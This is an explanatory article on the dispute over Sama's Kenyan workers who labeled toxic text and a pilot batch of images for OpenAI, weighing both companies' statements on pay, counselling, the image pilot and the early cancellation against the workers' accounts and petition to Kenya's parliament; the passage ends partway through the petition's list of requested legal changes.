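# OpenAI's and Sama's responses to the 2023 report on Kenyan data labelers, and how the workers disputed them

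## What did TIME report, and who are the parties?

In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had relied on low-paid workers in Kenya to help keep the chatbot from producing violent, sexual and hateful text. The workers labeled data, which meant reading passages and marking each with a category so that an AI system could learn to recognize similar ones. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm also based in San Francisco, which employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for technology companies. The report started a dispute over what the workers earned, what help they got with the effects of the material, what OpenAI had ordered, and why Sama gave up the work. Both companies replied to TIME, but former workers have since contradicted those replies in the press and before Kenya's parliament. Some of them went on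 to found an organization, Techworker Community Africa (TCA).

### The two companies

TIME published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* in 2023, soon after OpenAI's breakthrough with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and gained more than a million users within a week. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was reportedly talking to investors about a valuation of $29 billion. Sama was called Samasource until early 2021, when it changed its name as part of its move from a non-profit to a business. Some Kenyan coverage still uses the old name.

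*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) reports that Sama markets itself as an "ethical AI" company whose mission is to provide "dignified digital work". Its executives like to say that the best way to help poor countries is to "give work, not aid", and the firm claims to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. According to Perrigo, this image helped Sama win contracts from Google, Microsoft and Walmart. The image also makes questions about pay and counselling matter more for Sama than they would for an outsourcing firm that competed only on price.

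### Why a filter needs labeled examples

GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words that OpenAI had scraped from the internet. Some of that text was abusive, and GPT-3 was hard to sell because it also produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo wrote that hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training text by hand. So OpenAI borrowed a method from Facebook and other social media companies and set out to train a separate AI system solely to detect toxic text.

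Such a detector learns to recognize hate speech or sexual abuse from examples that people have labeled. A labeler reads a passage and records which category it belongs to, if any. Developers then train the detector on a large number of these labeled passages, adjusting it gradually until its output is close to the human labels. After that, it can sort passages that no person has labeled. The examples have to include severe material, because a detector trained only on mild cases is likely to miss the worst ones, so somebody has to read the severe material first.

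The labels also have to be consistent, which is difficult in borderline cases. In early March 2022, a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with an ambiguous plot counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw includes the question but no answer.

The finished detector would check ChatGPT's text before it reached users and help remove toxic passages from training data before a later model could learn from them. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to TIME that the Kenyan workers had contributed to both efforts, and called classifying and filtering harmful material "a necessary step". Nobody disputes that this was the purpose of the text labeling. In July 2023, after former workers had petitioned parliament, OpenAI made a statement about annotation in general that added little about the Sama project. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports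 the company's statement that human annotation is one of the ways it collects feedback and guides its models "toward safer behaviour in the real world".

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's filtering relies on Sama's labels. OpenAI does not disclose the names of its outsourcers. Perrigo said in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), that Sama was the only firm publicly known to have done this work for ChatGPT.

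### What TIME had to go on

Perrigo's OpenAI story grew out of his 2022 investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. He told CJR that he learned OpenAI had been a Sama client only after publishing that investigation, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was still reporting the OpenAI story.

Perrigo worked from hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, some of them payslips. He also spoke to four of the Sama employees on the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. The details of the contracts, the rate OpenAI paid and the billing for a later image project come from the documents. Three of the employees described the daily workload and basic salary, and all four described their experience of counselling. The four may not be typical of the few dozen workers on the project, because they are a small group and agreed to talk to a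 reporter. However, Perrigo could check what they told him about money against the payslips.

TIME's owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, runs the software company Salesforce, which is an investor in Sama. TIME disclosed this connection in a later article. If the tie had any influence, it would have given the magazine a reason to go easy on Sama.

According to the documents, OpenAI signed three contracts in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label textual descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama formed a team for each subject. Most members of each team were junior labelers, whom Sama called "agents", and more senior quality analysts checked their work. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, ranging from around 100 words to well over 1,000. The material included child sexual abuse, bestiality, incest, murder, torture, suicide and self-harm, some of it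 in graphic detail.

Both companies accept that they agreed on $200,000, and both told TIME that OpenAI never paid the full sum because the contracts ended early. OpenAI put the value at "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership". TIME reported that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, a range Sama disputes.

### Labeling for OpenAI, moderation for Facebook

Sama did two kinds of work with disturbing content in Kenya, and later coverage often conflates them. From 2019 it supplied Facebook with content moderators, who reviewed material users had posted, much of it images and video, and decided whether it should stay up. When Perrigo described the operation in February 2022, the Nairobi office handled moderation for all of Sub-Saharan Africa. Nearly 200 people from across the continent worked there, and between them they spoke at least 11 African languages. They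 used software Facebook had designed, and Sama's managers set a target of 50 seconds for each decision.

That investigation had a wider base than the OpenAI one. Perrigo spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees and went through hundreds of pages of company emails, payslips and contracts. Most of his sources stayed anonymous, but two former employees let him use their names. One was Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama fired in 2019 after he had led an attempt to organize a strike. (Sama denies that there was any strike or labor action.)

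The OpenAI labelers, by contrast, read text. Their decisions went to OpenAI as training material and were not used to remove content from websites. The two groups had the same employer and handled similar content, but their clients, contracts and sizes were different. The difference between text and video also matters. Perrigo admitted to CJR that it took him a while to grasp how reading could traumatize someone, because he was used to talking to moderators who watched videos.

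Many of the OpenAI labelers call themselves content moderators, and journalists have adopted the term, which adds to the confusion. In *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, Musau (2023) even described them as the moderators who built the chatbot.

The confusion is clearest in the headcounts. TIME reported around three dozen workers on the OpenAI project. Quartz wrote of "200 underpaid Kenyans", a number that almost certainly comes from the Facebook project, where TIME had counted nearly 200 moderators in 2022 and some 200 people were about to lose their jobs in early 2023. In the same article, Quartz wrote that the OpenAI workers watched videos, which was part of the Facebook job. It also wrote that Sama was closing its Nairobi office "for good", but then reported that Sama had invited the dismissed staff to apply for other openings in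 its East African offices.

A rough check against the contracts supports using three dozen, rather than two hundred, as the number of workers. At the agreed rate of $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work. Two hundred people working nine-hour shifts, five days a week, would use up those hours in less than two weeks. Three dozen would take about ten weeks, which is much closer to the roughly four months that the labeling lasted, though it suggests that even they did not all work on the project full time.

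The two strands also cross in time, which is one more reason that people mix them up. Perrigo's reporting gives these dates:

- November 2021: OpenAI begins sending text to Sama for labeling.
- 14 February 2022: TIME publishes its investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook.
- February 2022: Sama cancels all its work for OpenAI.
- March 2022: Sama delivers its last batch of labeled text to OpenAI.
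- 10 January 2023: Sama announces that it is leaving content moderation altogether.
- 18 January 2023: TIME publishes its investigation of the OpenAI project.

The labeling thus ended about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before TIME reported on the work. Quartz says the project finished in November 2022, but it seems to have mistaken the date of ChatGPT's release for the end of the work.

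### Techworker Community Africa and the moderators' union

Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, two of the former workers who have spoken most openly about the project, are also founders of Techworker Community Africa (TCA). According to TCA, the other three founders are Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. The founding date is less certain. TIME's September profile *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) says he founded the organization that year with his own savings, and doesn't mention the other four founders. TCA's website calls it a "newly-formed NGO" but gives no year.

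TCA's NGO teaches African tech workers and students about their rights, offers training and psychological support, and campaigns for better wages. The founders also set up a for-profit data agency and a DAO (a decentralized autonomous organization, whose members typically govern it through rules written in software). Techworker Community Africa's *FAQs* list the agency's services, which include data labeling, text annotation and content moderation. Sama used to sell these kinds of work, so TCA has a commercial as well as a moral interest in how clients think about the treatment of data workers.

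Techworker Community Africa (TCA) claims on its home page to be a collective of more than 4,000. The same page offers clients teams of one to "4000+ workers", so the figure may describe the labor TCA could call on rather than its membership. ICTworks' *African Digital Colonialism* (2025) puts the number of workers TCA represents at more than 400. That is the usual figure for the African Content Moderators Union, and ICTworks may have confused the two.

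The union came first. More than 150 moderators met at a Nairobi hotel at the start of May 2023 and resolved to form it, according to *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023) by Foxglove, a London legal non-profit that supports the workers. The moderators had worked on TikTok, YouTube and Facebook as well as ChatGPT, so the OpenAI labelers were only one part of a wider movement. By that autumn organizers put membership at around 400, according to Context's *Mental trauma*. A year later TIME reported more than 400 members, and the union was still waiting for official registration. Okinyi is its chairperson. Mathenge is one of its founders and its administrator, according to the biography on Sundance Collab's *Richard Mathenge*. The union and TCA share leaders, but Okinyi set up TCA as a separate organization. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* covers the campaign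 of a third separate Kenyan organization, the Data Labelers Association.

These overlapping roles make it easy to credit Techworker Community Africa (TCA) with statements that its founders made as individuals. TCA's description of its origins refers in general terms to Africans who do low-paid data-training work, often in poor conditions and with little acknowledgment, and does not name Sama or OpenAI. The specific allegations come from people describing their own jobs. Okinyi told TIME that he had read and labeled thousands of descriptions of toxic content for low pay, and that his mental health and marriage had suffered. Mathenge joined Sama in 2021 and labeled laser-scan images for self-driving cars before the firm moved him to the OpenAI texts, where he was a team lead. He told TheWrap that he and his colleagues had earned about $1 an hour, a figure that is his own recollection and is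 lower than TIME's.

The petition to parliament belongs with these personal accounts, because the former workers who filed it were describing jobs they had held. They filed it in July 2023, before TCA existed if TIME's date is right, and asked for an investigation of both companies. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* names four of the petitioners: Okinyi, Alex Mwaura, Bill Mulinya and a Richard Mwaura, who appears to be Mathenge. The petitioners complained of poor pay, unpaid dues and having had no psychosocial support while they worked on ChatGPT.

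## Were the workers fairly paid and properly supported?

Sama and its former workers disagree sharply about hourly pay, but the monthly figures they have given are fairly close. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides refer to different jobs, hours and benchmarks. Counselling is harder to judge because Sama describes what it offered, while the workers describe what they were able to use.

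### What each side said about pay

Three of the employees Perrigo interviewed said agents, the junior labelers, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Agents got about $70 more a month because the material was explicit, and they could earn commission for accuracy and speed. An agent earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. A quality analyst who met every target could make $2 an hour.

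Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but its spokesperson would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. In a statement to Quartz, quoted in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), Sama said it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, which it described as more than double the minimum wage and well above the living wage. Mathenge's estimate of about $1 an hour is still the lowest, and *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) reports him saying that the pay was sometimes less.

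The table converts these claims on the assumption of a 180-hour month, meaning 20 shifts of nine hours with breaks counted as working time.

| Source | Claim as given | Equivalent at 180 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, to Perrigo | Agent's basic salary: $170 a month | $0.94 an hour |
| Workers, to Perrigo | Basic salary plus bonus: about $240 a month | $1.33 an hour |
| Perrigo | Take-home pay: $1.32 to $2 an hour | $238 to $360 a month |
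| Sama, to Perrigo | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax | $263 to $673 a month |
| Sama, to Quartz | $210 to $323 a month | $1.17 to $1.79 an hour |
| Mathenge, to Kantrowitz | About $1 an hour | About $180 a month |

Sama's hourly and monthly pay ranges are inconsistent at these hours. An hourly wage of $3.74 would come to about $673 a month, more than twice the top of the range Sama gave Quartz. Its lowest hourly wage would also come to more per month than its lowest monthly wage. The gap would be wider in a month with 22 shifts, or if the monthly figures are before tax, which Sama did not specify. The most likely explanation is that the ranges cover different staff. The hourly range may include team leaders, for example, while the monthly one describes ordinary labelers. Sama may also have counted bonuses or benefits in one range but not the other.

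The monthly range Sama gave Quartz as a clarification, 26,600 to 40,000 shillings, is consistent with what the agents said they earned. An agent's salary and explicit-content bonus add up to roughly 29,600 shillings. Mathenge's figure of a dollar an hour is close to an agent's salary without the bonus. He may have been thinking of basic pay, although as a team lead he should have earned more than an agent.

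### Which minimum wage, and which living wage?

Kenya has no single minimum wage. Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, which is more than agents took home but less than a quality analyst could make. Sama referred only to "the minimum wage in Kenya". For its lowest salary to be more than double that minimum, the minimum must have been under 13,300 shillings a month, or about 58 cents an hour. Perrigo's benchmark is therefore about 2.6 times Sama's, a much larger gap than the one between the two sides' figures for an agent's monthly pay. In 2022 Sama claimed to pay three times the minimum wage, but that claim was about its Facebook work, so it doesn't show what the OpenAI labelers earned.

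Sama also told Quartz that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. That is about 25 times its monthly pay range converted to an hourly rate, a much larger gap than the difference in living costs could explain. The statement BigDATAwire quotes includes no calculation.

Sama's own figures weaken its claims about the living wage. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) report in *The poverty of ethical AI* that the Sama team that measured its social impact recommended a living wage of 27,469 shillings a month in Kenya for 2022. The lowest salary in the range Sama reported to Quartz in January 2023 was below that, so not everyone in the range can have earned "well above the living wage". Sama calculated that the living wage had risen by 14.3% in 2022, which implies about 24,000 shillings for the year before. An agent's basic salary was below both amounts. The bonus raised an agent's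 pay above both, at least before tax, but Sama paid the bonus because the labelers were reading about rape and child abuse.

This was also true outside the OpenAI project. When Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama's centers in April and May 2023, one worker in Kenya showed them a payslip with base pay of 23,805 shillings, although another reported 28,000. A senior manager told them that Sama treated the living wage as "a benchmark" and that all staff reached it once bonuses and benefits were counted, but Sama's marketing presented it as a minimum standard.

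Many workers still did better at Sama than they would have elsewhere. Muldoon and colleagues cite a randomized trial from 2017 to 2020, in which MIT researchers found that people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not. One senior manager estimated that Sama paid 10 to 15% above the market rate for outsourcing firms. Sama claimed a much larger advantage to Quartz, saying it paid nearly double what other content moderation firms in East Africa did. Both statements could be true because the comparison groups are different.

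### What the $12.50 an hour covered

OpenAI's contracts set the rate it would pay Sama at $12.50 an hour, which Perrigo calculated was six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of labelers, quality analysts and team leaders.

The difference, then, is not all profit, but supervision explains only part of it. Even if every agent had their own full-time analyst and team leader, which is far more supervision than any real team would have, the three would together take home $7.18 an hour: $1.44 for the agent, $2 for the analyst and $3.74 for the leader (the highest wage Sama mentioned). That would leave more than $5 for tax, benefits, premises and profit. Sama's reply to TIME did not break down the costs, so its margin is unknown.

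OpenAI's understanding of the rate is unclear. It told Kantrowitz that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, but this is his paraphrase, and "contractors" could mean the firm or its workers. OpenAI may have meant the rate it paid Sama for each worker's time, which would be accurate but wouldn't address the complaint about wages. If it instead thought the workers received $12.50, it had misunderstood what it was paying for under the contract.

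In 2024, CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reported that documents *60 Minutes* reviewed showed the same rate of $12.50 an hour per worker. Sama told the program that it had paid a fair wage for the region. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, disagreed and said that the $1.50 to $2 an hour workers earned was before tax. His account is weaker evidence about the OpenAI labelers' pay because he described screening social media content and is among some 200 people suing Sama and Meta.

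### How much did the labelers have to read?

Three workers told Perrigo that they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages per nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Okinyi later said he often read up to 700 a day, according to The Guardian, as cited in Business Insider's *Content moderators who worked on ChatGPT say they were traumatized* (2023).

A worker who took no breaks would have nearly eight minutes per passage with 70 passages, about two minutes with 250, and 46 seconds with 700. The last pace is feasible only if most of the passages are short. Okinyi's figure may be high because he was checking other people's labels, since Kantrowitz describes him as a quality analyst on Mathenge's team.

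The contracts allow a rough check on the lower figures. OpenAI's estimate of $150,000 for the whole partnership would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50, or about 1,330 shifts. In that time, the teams would have labeled around 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at 150 to 250 a shift. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI sent tens of thousands, which fits Sama's number better. This is only weak support for Sama, though, because several people may have labeled the same passage to make the results more reliable. Seventy may also have been a minimum, and workers may have had to do far more to earn commission.

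OpenAI said it set no productivity targets, which would make any target Sama's own. Workers told CBS News that Sama pushed them to finish assignments faster than its clients required, which Sama denies. The workers said their reward for fast work was a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken, and that finishing a six-month contract in three months could leave them without pay for the remaining three.

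### Was counselling available in practice?

All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One described recurring visions after reading about bestiality committed in front of a child. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he saw his team become withdrawn and reluctant to come to work, and Okinyi described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. These are the workers' own accounts. A former Sama worker described a psychiatric evaluation to CBS News, but it appears to concern the people suing Sama and Meta, so it can't confirm the effects of reading text for OpenAI.

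The four interviewees agreed that they were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but said the sessions did not help, and were rare because Sama wanted workers to be more productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Mathenge said that a counsellor did come "at some point" but seemed unqualified, asking little more than his name and how he found the work.

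Sama called the claim about group sessions "incorrect". It told Perrigo that workers could have both individual and group sessions with licensed mental health therapists at any time. In August 2023 it told Business Insider that its medical benefits also covered the cost of seeing professionals such as psychiatrists, and it later told CBS News that the counsellors were "fully-licensed professionals". Sama did not give the counsellors' qualifications or the number of sessions they held in any of these statements, though publishing both would do much to settle the matter.

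The former workers' petition also overstated its case. It claimed that they had no psychosocial support, which conflicts with what Mathenge told Kantrowitz and with the accounts in TIME.

Both sides could be right about individual counselling if Sama offered sessions but set targets that made them hard to attend. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama's monitoring software classed each worker's time under headings such as "productive", "idle", "wellness" and "bathroom break". Workers who missed their daily target sometimes had to stay an extra hour without pay, and those who fell behind over a week might have to work an unpaid Saturday shift, so an hour with a counsellor could easily mean an hour of unpaid work later. The researchers observed this in 2023, after the OpenAI project, but it closely matches what the four labelers had told TIME.

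### Fairwork's assessments

The main outside evidence on Sama comes from Fairwork, a research project run by the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It scores companies out of 10, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Fairwork awards a point only when it has clear evidence that the company meets the standard, so a missing point doesn't prove that the company fell short.

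Sama approached Fairwork in early 2023. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) drew on 46 interviews, some with people Sama invited and others with people the researchers found without its knowledge. Sama initially appeared to meet none of Fairwork's principles. Workers reported unpaid overtime, burnout and depression, and one worked 60 hours a week or more, above Kenya's legal limit of 58. Muldoon and colleagues' publication uses the same fieldwork and shares several authors with the Fairwork report, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

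After seeing these findings in August 2023, Sama made 24 changes. It committed to paying base salaries at or above the living wage from September, which meant a rise of up to 15% for about 4,000 workers, and it began to monitor overtime. Cant and colleagues then gave Sama 5 out of 10, including full marks for pay and conditions.

The follow-up by Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to 3. Sama took part but did not grant access to its sites or approve a survey of all staff. The researchers instead interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and social media. The lower score does not show that conditions had worsened, because Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but in 2025 counted only existing policies and promises that had led to concrete improvements. Fairwork says that some conditions had improved, but it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes.

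Pay was still a problem. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, but Fairwork found that Sama's living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding dependents. Interviewees also said that compulsory activities, including wellness sessions, could fall outside their paid hours. In response, Sama changed its overtime policy to count this time as paid work and told workers and managers about the change. Fairwork accepted the new policy as enough for the first of its two points on pay.

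All these interviews took place at least a year after the OpenAI labeling ended, when Sama had already left text work to focus on images, so they can't establish what happened on the OpenAI teams. But they make the labelers' complaints about pressure and counselling more believable, because people on other projects described similar problems to different interviewers.

Sama told Perrigo in 2024, for his profile of Okinyi, that nobody had reported mental health problems or family breakdown to the firm while working there. Even if that is true, it is poor evidence that the workers were well, because Cant and colleagues found a "culture of fear" in which workers often avoided raising problems with managers. Sama also knew the texts were explicit, since it was already paying the workers extra for that reason.

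### What responsibility did OpenAI accept?

In January 2023 OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing the workers' pay and mental health support. It said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered wellness programs and one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and used specially trained staff for sensitive information. OpenAI had also understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty. It repeated this defence to Kantrowitz in May and said Sama's commitment to good practices was one reason it had hired the firm.

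OpenAI did not explain what this understanding was based on. It told Kantrowitz that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. Kantrowitz gives no date for this exchange, but Sama announced its departure ten months after delivering its last labels, so OpenAI may not have asked until the work was over. The right to refuse tasks would also have been of little use to people who badly needed the job. Mathenge called finding work in Kenya during the pandemic "a blessing in itself".

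OpenAI may have believed in good faith that the safeguards existed. Even Sama's top managers told Cant and colleagues that they had not known how widely the firm used one-month contracts. But OpenAI belongs to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that in 2021, the year OpenAI signed its contracts with Sama, published recommendations on buying data labeling. According to Muldoon and colleagues' summary, these called on AI companies to choose suppliers ethically, set appropriate payment terms and communicate directly with workers. Communicating directly with workers would have given OpenAI a way to learn about conditions without relying on Sama's managers.

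By the summer of 2023 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on its own role. It told ITWeb Africa in July, and Business Insider in August, that annotation should be done "humanely and willingly" and that it therefore set and shared its own "ethical and wellness standards". OpenAI did not describe the standards in the statement or say when it had introduced them. It could have checked whether Sama was meeting them if they already applied in 2021, but standards introduced later would have no bearing on how OpenAI treated the Kenyan labelers.

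The nearest thing to a public version is a footnote in the system card for GPT-4, a safety document that OpenAI released with the model in March 2023. OpenAI says there that all annotators can opt out of unpleasant tasks, raise objections and receive "a market wage". For sensitive content, it relies on its suppliers' features, such as mandatory breaks and blurring. This is more specific than the statement about wellness standards, but a market wage can be lower than a living wage, and blurring helps people who review images but not those who have to read text to label it.

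OpenAI's later statements are shorter. According to Perrigo's 2024 profile of Okinyi, OpenAI said it had not known about the working conditions at Sama and no longer used the firm. The same year, OpenAI and Meta told CBS News that they were committed to safe working conditions, including fair wages and access to counselling. CBS's report of that commitment gave no figure for a fair wage and did not explain how the companies would check what their suppliers paid.

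## What did OpenAI ask for, and why did the work end early?

OpenAI ordered two kinds of work from Sama. The larger was text labeling, which Sama agreed to do for a year but stopped after about five months. The other was a trial project to collect images. It lasted a few weeks at most, but Sama gives it as the reason for ending both.

The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), about Karen Hao's reporting in Nairobi, cites an OpenAI research paper on where the texts came from. People had written some of them and AI systems had generated others. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the texts before sending them to Sama, so the company knew what they contained. The first passages were no more than two sentences long, but later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. Alex Kairu, who labeled violent passages, and Bill Mulinya,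 a team leader, did not know at first that their client was OpenAI.

### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama began pilot work on the second project, which was to find sexual and violent images and deliver them to OpenAI. According to Perrigo, some of the images were illegal under U.S. law. OpenAI did not tell him what it wanted them for, beyond saying that labeling harmful images was "a necessary step" in making its tools safer. He thought the work had nothing to do with ChatGPT and pointed out that OpenAI also builds image generators. OpenAI later mentioned its "pretraining filters", which suggests that it wanted examples for a filter that would remove harmful images from an image generator's training data, the same method it was using for text.

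Sama delivered a sample batch of 1,400 images that month. Perrigo saw a billing document that lists them by OpenAI's internal codes. Some images are labeled C4, the code for child sexual abuse, and others have codes for severe sexual or violent material. The document shows that OpenAI paid $787.50 for the batch.

That comes to about 56 cents an image, which would be an odd price to agree on. The total equals exactly 63 hours, or seven nine-hour shifts, at $12.50, the hourly rate in the text contracts. Sama therefore probably charged for the pilot by the hour, and the whole batch may have taken one person less than two weeks.

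### Where the two accounts conflict

Sama told Perrigo that its agreement to collect images did not mention illegal content. It said OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's East Africa team alerted executives "right away", and the company ended the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel its remaining OpenAI projects. Sama also blamed its own staff, saying the people dealing with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels. After a review, it dismissed staff and introduced new rules for vetting sales.

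OpenAI gave TIME two statements. In the first, it confirmed that it had received 1,400 images, including C4 images. In the second, it said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 content, did not need it for its filters and told its own employees to avoid it. OpenAI said that when Sama reported having tried to collect such content, it told Sama that there had been a "miscommunication" and that it did not want the material. It also said it had not opened "the content in question" and so could not confirm whether any of it was C4.

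OpenAI's two statements can be reconciled, because the company could have taken the codes in its first statement from Sama's labels or paperwork without opening any files. The billing document shows only that somebody classed some of the images as C4, and no one has publicly confirmed that the classification was right.

OpenAI and Sama agree on the size of the batch and the codes attached to it, and that Sama raised the problem with OpenAI. They disagree about whether OpenAI had asked for the illegal material, but this conflict is narrower than it seems because Sama described what OpenAI wrote, while OpenAI described what it intended. In the statements Perrigo quotes, OpenAI does not deny sending additional instructions.

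OpenAI may have sent Sama its full list of codes so that workers could set aside anything in the worst category, and Sama's staff may have taken it as a list of things to find. Or somebody at OpenAI may have asked for C4 images, whatever the company's policy was. The additional instructions would show which is right, but Perrigo's article includes only Sama's description of them. The dates of the messages between the two companies would also help by showing whether OpenAI corrected the mistake before or after it paid a bill that listed C4 images.

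Deliberately ordering child sexual abuse material would have been reckless. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, a later policy page, acknowledges that possessing this material is illegal in the United States and that companies may not use it even to test the safety of their models. The law makes a misunderstanding more plausible, but the page isn't evidence of what an OpenAI employee wrote in February 2022.

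Sama says its team raised concerns right away and that it stopped the work immediately, but by then its staff had collected, sorted and delivered 1,400 images, some of them labeled C4. Either the team raised its concerns after the delivery, or the concerns took time to reach anyone who could stop the work.

It is also unclear who collected the images. In the Guardian article *'It's destroyed me completely'*, Rowe (2023) reports that, according to the former workers, 51 people in Nairobi worked on the OpenAI account and reviewed texts "and some images". That is more than the roughly three dozen Perrigo counted on the text teams. The image pilot or staff turnover might explain some of the difference.

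### Two reasons for the cancellation

Four Sama employees, however, told Perrigo that their managers had said the firm was ending its work for OpenAI because of TIME's investigation of its Facebook moderation, published on 14 February 2022. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior executives on Slack: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

The timing fits the managers' explanation, and Sama had good reason to worry about publicity that week. Internal messages Perrigo saw show executives in San Francisco struggling with the reaction to the article. zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary, wanted Sama to remove evidence of their business relationship from its website. Sama did so, and zeroG later stopped using the firm.

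But the timing fits Sama's explanation just as well, because the image pilot took place in the same month. Gonzalez gives no reason for the decision in the message, as Perrigo quotes it. The four employees had worked on text and were passing on what managers had told them. Those managers may not have known about the images or may not have wanted to discuss them. Perrigo was also reporting on the effects of his own article, although he gave Sama's explanation in full.

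TIME's article about the Facebook moderators can't by itself explain why Sama dropped OpenAI first, since Sama kept the Facebook contract, worth $3.9 million, for almost another year. The image pilot better explains why Sama singled out OpenAI, but it doesn't fully explain why Sama also cancelled the text labeling instead of ending only the pilot. Sama had been labeling text for OpenAI since November without any reported objection from its executives.

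The two reasons make more sense together. Sama's executives learned that a client's project had produced images classed as illegal, either just before or just after a magazine accused the firm of mistreating people who looked at disturbing material. The pilot gave Sama a reason to leave the client, and the article made staying riskier, because a second story, this time involving child abuse images, could have cost Sama far more than the OpenAI contracts were worth. A first warning from the East Africa team to executives dated before 14 February would show that the pilot came first, but not why Sama ended the work.

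Sama has described the ending in other ways. Its human resources staff told the labelers that the company did not want to expose them to such content again. In July 2023 a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Sama had cancelled the contract because of a dispute with OpenAI over "a related project", which is consistent with its statement to TIME but leaves out the illegal images. Sama's description was vaguer still by May 2024, when *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (Wangari, 2024) quoted it as saying that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". This is accurate if it refers to the images, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole relationship, because the text labeling lasted about five months and accounted for nearly all the money.

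### What the cancellation cost the workers

Sama told the labelers at a meeting in late February 2022 that the work was ending, and delivered its last batch of text in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. One worker told Perrigo that the team had objected because they relied on the labeling to support their families. Some lost their jobs, but most moved to other Sama projects that paid less and had no explicit-content bonus, which had made up nearly 30% of an agent's monthly income.

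The workers said the texts had harmed them, but they also objected when Sama ended the work. The two complaints are compatible, since someone can need a job that is making them ill. The objection shows that ending the contracts did little to remedy the harm for people who had no other work at the same pay.

The work ended eight months early, but the teams may have lost less than eight months of work. If OpenAI's figure of about $150,000 is what it paid, the teams had used three quarters of the agreed $200,000 in five months. At that pace, the remaining $50,000 would have lasted less than two more months. The loss would be larger if OpenAI would have extended the contracts, but neither company has discussed that possibility.

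Sama later said it had offered the labelers other work. Futurism's *It has destroyed me completely*, which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, reports that the offers were for other moderation projects. If that wording is exact, the offers are hard to reconcile with what human resources had told the workers about protecting them from harmful content.

### The petition to parliament

Four of the former workers, Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on 11 July 2023. Musau reports that they acted for the whole team. Foxglove backed the petition, and the Nairobi lawyer Mercy Mutemi urged lawmakers to investigate.

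The petitioners said that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". Kairu's and Mulinya's accounts to the Journal support this complaint. Mulinya's team had been labeling street scenes, such as cars and traffic signs, until the job changed in November 2021, and the passages they labeled became longer as the project went on. The petition also claimed that the workers had no psychosocial support, but Okinyi told the Journal about counselling sessions of 30 minutes to an hour, which he found useless.

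The petitioners also said that the contract had ended abruptly and that Sama had sent them home while they were seriously ill. Nairobi News reports that they also claimed they had not received all their dues, but it gives no amount. Some of the labelers did lose their jobs. But Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya moved to other work at Sama and stayed until late 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal, so on this point the petition is more accurate for some of their colleagues than for these three.

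The petitioners asked the Public Petitions Committee to investigate Sama and the other Kenyan firms that do such work for OpenAI, Meta, TikTok, Google and Microsoft. They wanted the inquiry to cover the Ministry of Labour's part in protecting young workers, and they wanted companies that had contributed to exploitation to lose their licences. They also asked parliament for three changes to the law:

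- a new law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work
- an amendment to the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers
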